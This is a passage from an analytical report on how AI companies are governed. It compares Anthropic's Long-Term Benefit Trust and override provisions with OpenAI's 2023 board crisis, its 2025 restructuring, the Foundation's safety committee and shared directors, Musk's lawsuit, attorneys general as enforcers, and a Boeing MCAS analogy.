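Anthropic's legal status will also depend more on the trust. Today, the company would normally need the board and the founders to agree before it could drop that status. After the founders leave, ordinary shareholders will have the second vote, and they are the most likely to profit from a change. The main obstacle would then be a board elected mainly by the trust.

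Mowshowitz also concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He doubts that it is suited to the job, because it looks to him designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The directors it has chosen partly support his view. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has useful experience with products that can kill people and regulators who can refuse to approve them. But neither man made his career in AI, so both will depend on specialists to interpret test results.

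### Overruling the trust

Anthropic has said that under "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's reading of an earlier charter, found the voting thresholds but said its main concerns remained. Loops found nothing in the charter in force before the listing that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

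Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. NDTV Profit reports that employees other than the co-founders are due to receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no money. Employees may use those votes to help overrule the trust, though the published accounts do not specify this.

There is good reason to have some way to bypass the trustees, since they choose their own successors and a bad group could otherwise stay in power indefinitely. Giving employees a say is also safer for the mission than giving investors one. But the trust is least likely to survive a dispute in which the founders and staff are on the same side, and OpenAI has already had such a dispute.

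### November 2023 at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do so because it controlled OpenAI's business. Its first duty was to the mission, and investors had no board seats, so Microsoft, the largest investor, could not vote against the decision despite having committed about $13 billion.

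Altman was chief executive again four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, after which most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk.

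The directors controlled the company's votes but couldn't stop its staff from leaving, and without its staff the company was worth very little. The directors made things worse by explaining almost nothing, so staff had to choose between trusting a chief executive they knew and believing an accusation made without examples. A board that had published its evidence, had a successor ready and had some support among senior researchers might have won, so the crisis does not prove that nonprofit control is bound to fail.

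An outside review later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model. If the directors had been trying to stop a particular release and had said why, some of the staff might have sided with them.

Shortly afterwards, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, as saying that a similar crisis could happen there. It also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson, who stressed that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Because the trust works through directors, a sudden rupture is less likely, but the trust is slower to act in an emergency.

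### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI's first for-profit arm capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

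OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. It removed the limit on profits but left the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, that safety would have priority and that OpenAI would stay in California. The last concession has more to do with jobs and taxes than with safety, which shows that a public official also has other interests to protect.

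The Foundation has an ordinary stake of 26%. It also holds Class N stock, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece written with Orson Aguilar. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. They warn that the company's articles do not define a safety and security decision. A vote on releasing a model would surely count, but it is unclear whether shortening a test from a month to a week would.

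Bracy also warns investors that the Foundation could sell its 26% stake and still control the board. That might be better for the public. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $260 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on charity. If it had already sold the stake, it could delay a model without that loss. Anthropic's trustees have never faced such a loss, because their share pays nothing.

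The agreements with the two attorneys general go further on safety than ordinary Delaware law. When OpenAI's directors decide safety or security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own rules would allow the release. Anthropic's trust is not known to have a comparable power to stop a release.

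### Two boards with the same people

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the board of the company it controls. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, calls this a structural conflict of interest. It concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

Under California's conditions, the Foundation had a year to add a director who was not also on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is the only other Foundation director who is not on the company's board. In July, OpenAI had appointed two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

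A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes. Even if Christiano and Kolter both voted to overrule the company, they would need the votes of four of the nine directors who also sit on the company's board. On most questions, the Foundation can therefore overrule the company only if some of the company's own directors agree.

The shared directors know what is going on inside the company, while a board of outsiders did badly in 2023 partly because it had lost touch with the staff. The law also requires the shared directors to put the mission first when they act for the Foundation. But they would be reviewing their own decisions, which people rarely find to be wrong.

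Several of them also have money in OpenAI's business partners. The report card says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. These interests are a reason to want more than two directors from outside the company, though they do not prove that any of the deals was unfair.

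The safety committee's power to halt a release depends on what its members know. According to the report card, a coalition called Not For Private Gain has questioned whether a handful of part-time directors can do the work. The report card also says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident, but its source is a careers website, so the claim needs better evidence. If the claim is true, the committee lost the employees best placed to tell it that a model was dangerous.

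Bracy warns shareholders that the Foundation might put the mission ahead of the share price, while the report card predicts that it never will. Both complaints could be right, because the Foundation has the power to badly damage OpenAI's profits, but the people who hold that power have little wish to use it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed another in federal court in August. He mainly claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, meaning an obligation to use his gifts for their intended purpose. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued.

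The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he had lost on a technicality and would appeal. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the result doesn't support either side on that question.

Musk's defeat shows how few people can enforce a charity's purpose. Musk, a competitor with an obvious interest in harming OpenAI, got to trial only because he was a founding donor who claimed OpenAI had made him personal promises. A member of the public who feared OpenAI's models would not have had even that much standing, and neither would most of its employees.

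The main enforcer is the state attorney general, who in California generally has ten years to bring such a case. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit and instead negotiated with OpenAI, securing the conditions on safety and the boards, which is more than Musk obtained. An attorney general can also act against whoever runs the company, founder or successor, and shareholders cannot abolish the office. But voters can elect someone less interested in AI, and the office's staff must also oversee thousands of other charities. Bonta has continued to pursue OpenAI since their agreement. The report card notes that his office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the Associated Press reported that he sued the company over it on 16 November 2026, after the card came out.

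Even a failed lawsuit can make public what a board kept private. According to the report card, the documents about Altman's investments came out because Musk's lawyers could demand them, and the attorneys general of ten states have since asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into his dealings.

### Does the structure make a difference?

Lévesque's report for AI Now finds that the leading companies all settle conflicts in favour of their finances. She chose these companies partly because their legal forms differ. Google belongs to an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has gone from nonprofit to capped profit to public benefit corporation, and Anthropic has added a trust. She reasons that if all three behave alike, the market matters more than the legal form.

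Three companies are too few to establish this, particularly as they compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. It is also hard to see what a structure has prevented, because a proposal that directors would obviously reject may never reach them or become public.

Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even at a cost to shareholders, NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic's defenders can point to this warning as one concrete effect, because people who bought shares after reading it will find it hard to complain in court if the company does this. Gadinis also expects a listed company to disclose more because investors keep asking questions, and thinks this could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure.

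Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 does not settle the argument. Its leaders refused the Pentagon's terms, which appears to have served the mission, but there is no public sign that the trust had to insist on it. In the same month, the company withdrew its promise to pause. The trust had already chosen several of the company's directors by then, so either the trustees and those directors agreed with the change or they failed to prevent it. Minutes of the board's discussion would help show which. The trust is not publicly known to have ever removed a director or overruled management.

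### Who decides on an ordinary Tuesday

| | Against investors | Against founders and chief executives | In daily engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Directors may refuse investors' demands | Weak, because controlling founders can help to drop it | No effect |
| Anthropic's Class F share | Very strong while the founders stay | None, since the founders hold it | Only through the founders' own management |
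| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Strong, unless a supermajority overrules it | Limited by the seventh seat | Advice only |
| OpenAI Foundation | Strong in law, but it gave way in 2023 | Strong in law, weak with shared boards | Its committee can halt a release |
| State attorney general | Strong | Strong | Mostly after the harm |

The decisions that mattered at Boeing were small and came early. Employees chose how to describe MCAS to the regulator, and managers cut hours from a test, without a board vote on either. Even if a trust or foundation had controlled Boeing's board in 2013, it would probably have learned about MCAS when everyone else did.

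Similar decisions at an AI developer might include how long to test for a particular ability, whether an odd result needs another week, or how to isolate an agent from the internet. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to these decisions because it can stop a release. By then, though, the company has spent the money and the staff have promised a date. The committee also has to know about the odd result, and the manager of the engineer who found it may prefer to call it noise.

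Before 2009, Boeing managers could not sign designs in place of the company's FAA-authorised engineers, and that safeguard did work at this level. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by naming the people who must approve each test environment and each release, and letting only the trust or the Foundation dismiss them or cut their pay. These people would also need the right to report directly to the trustees or directors. Neither company is known to have put such a rule in its charter.
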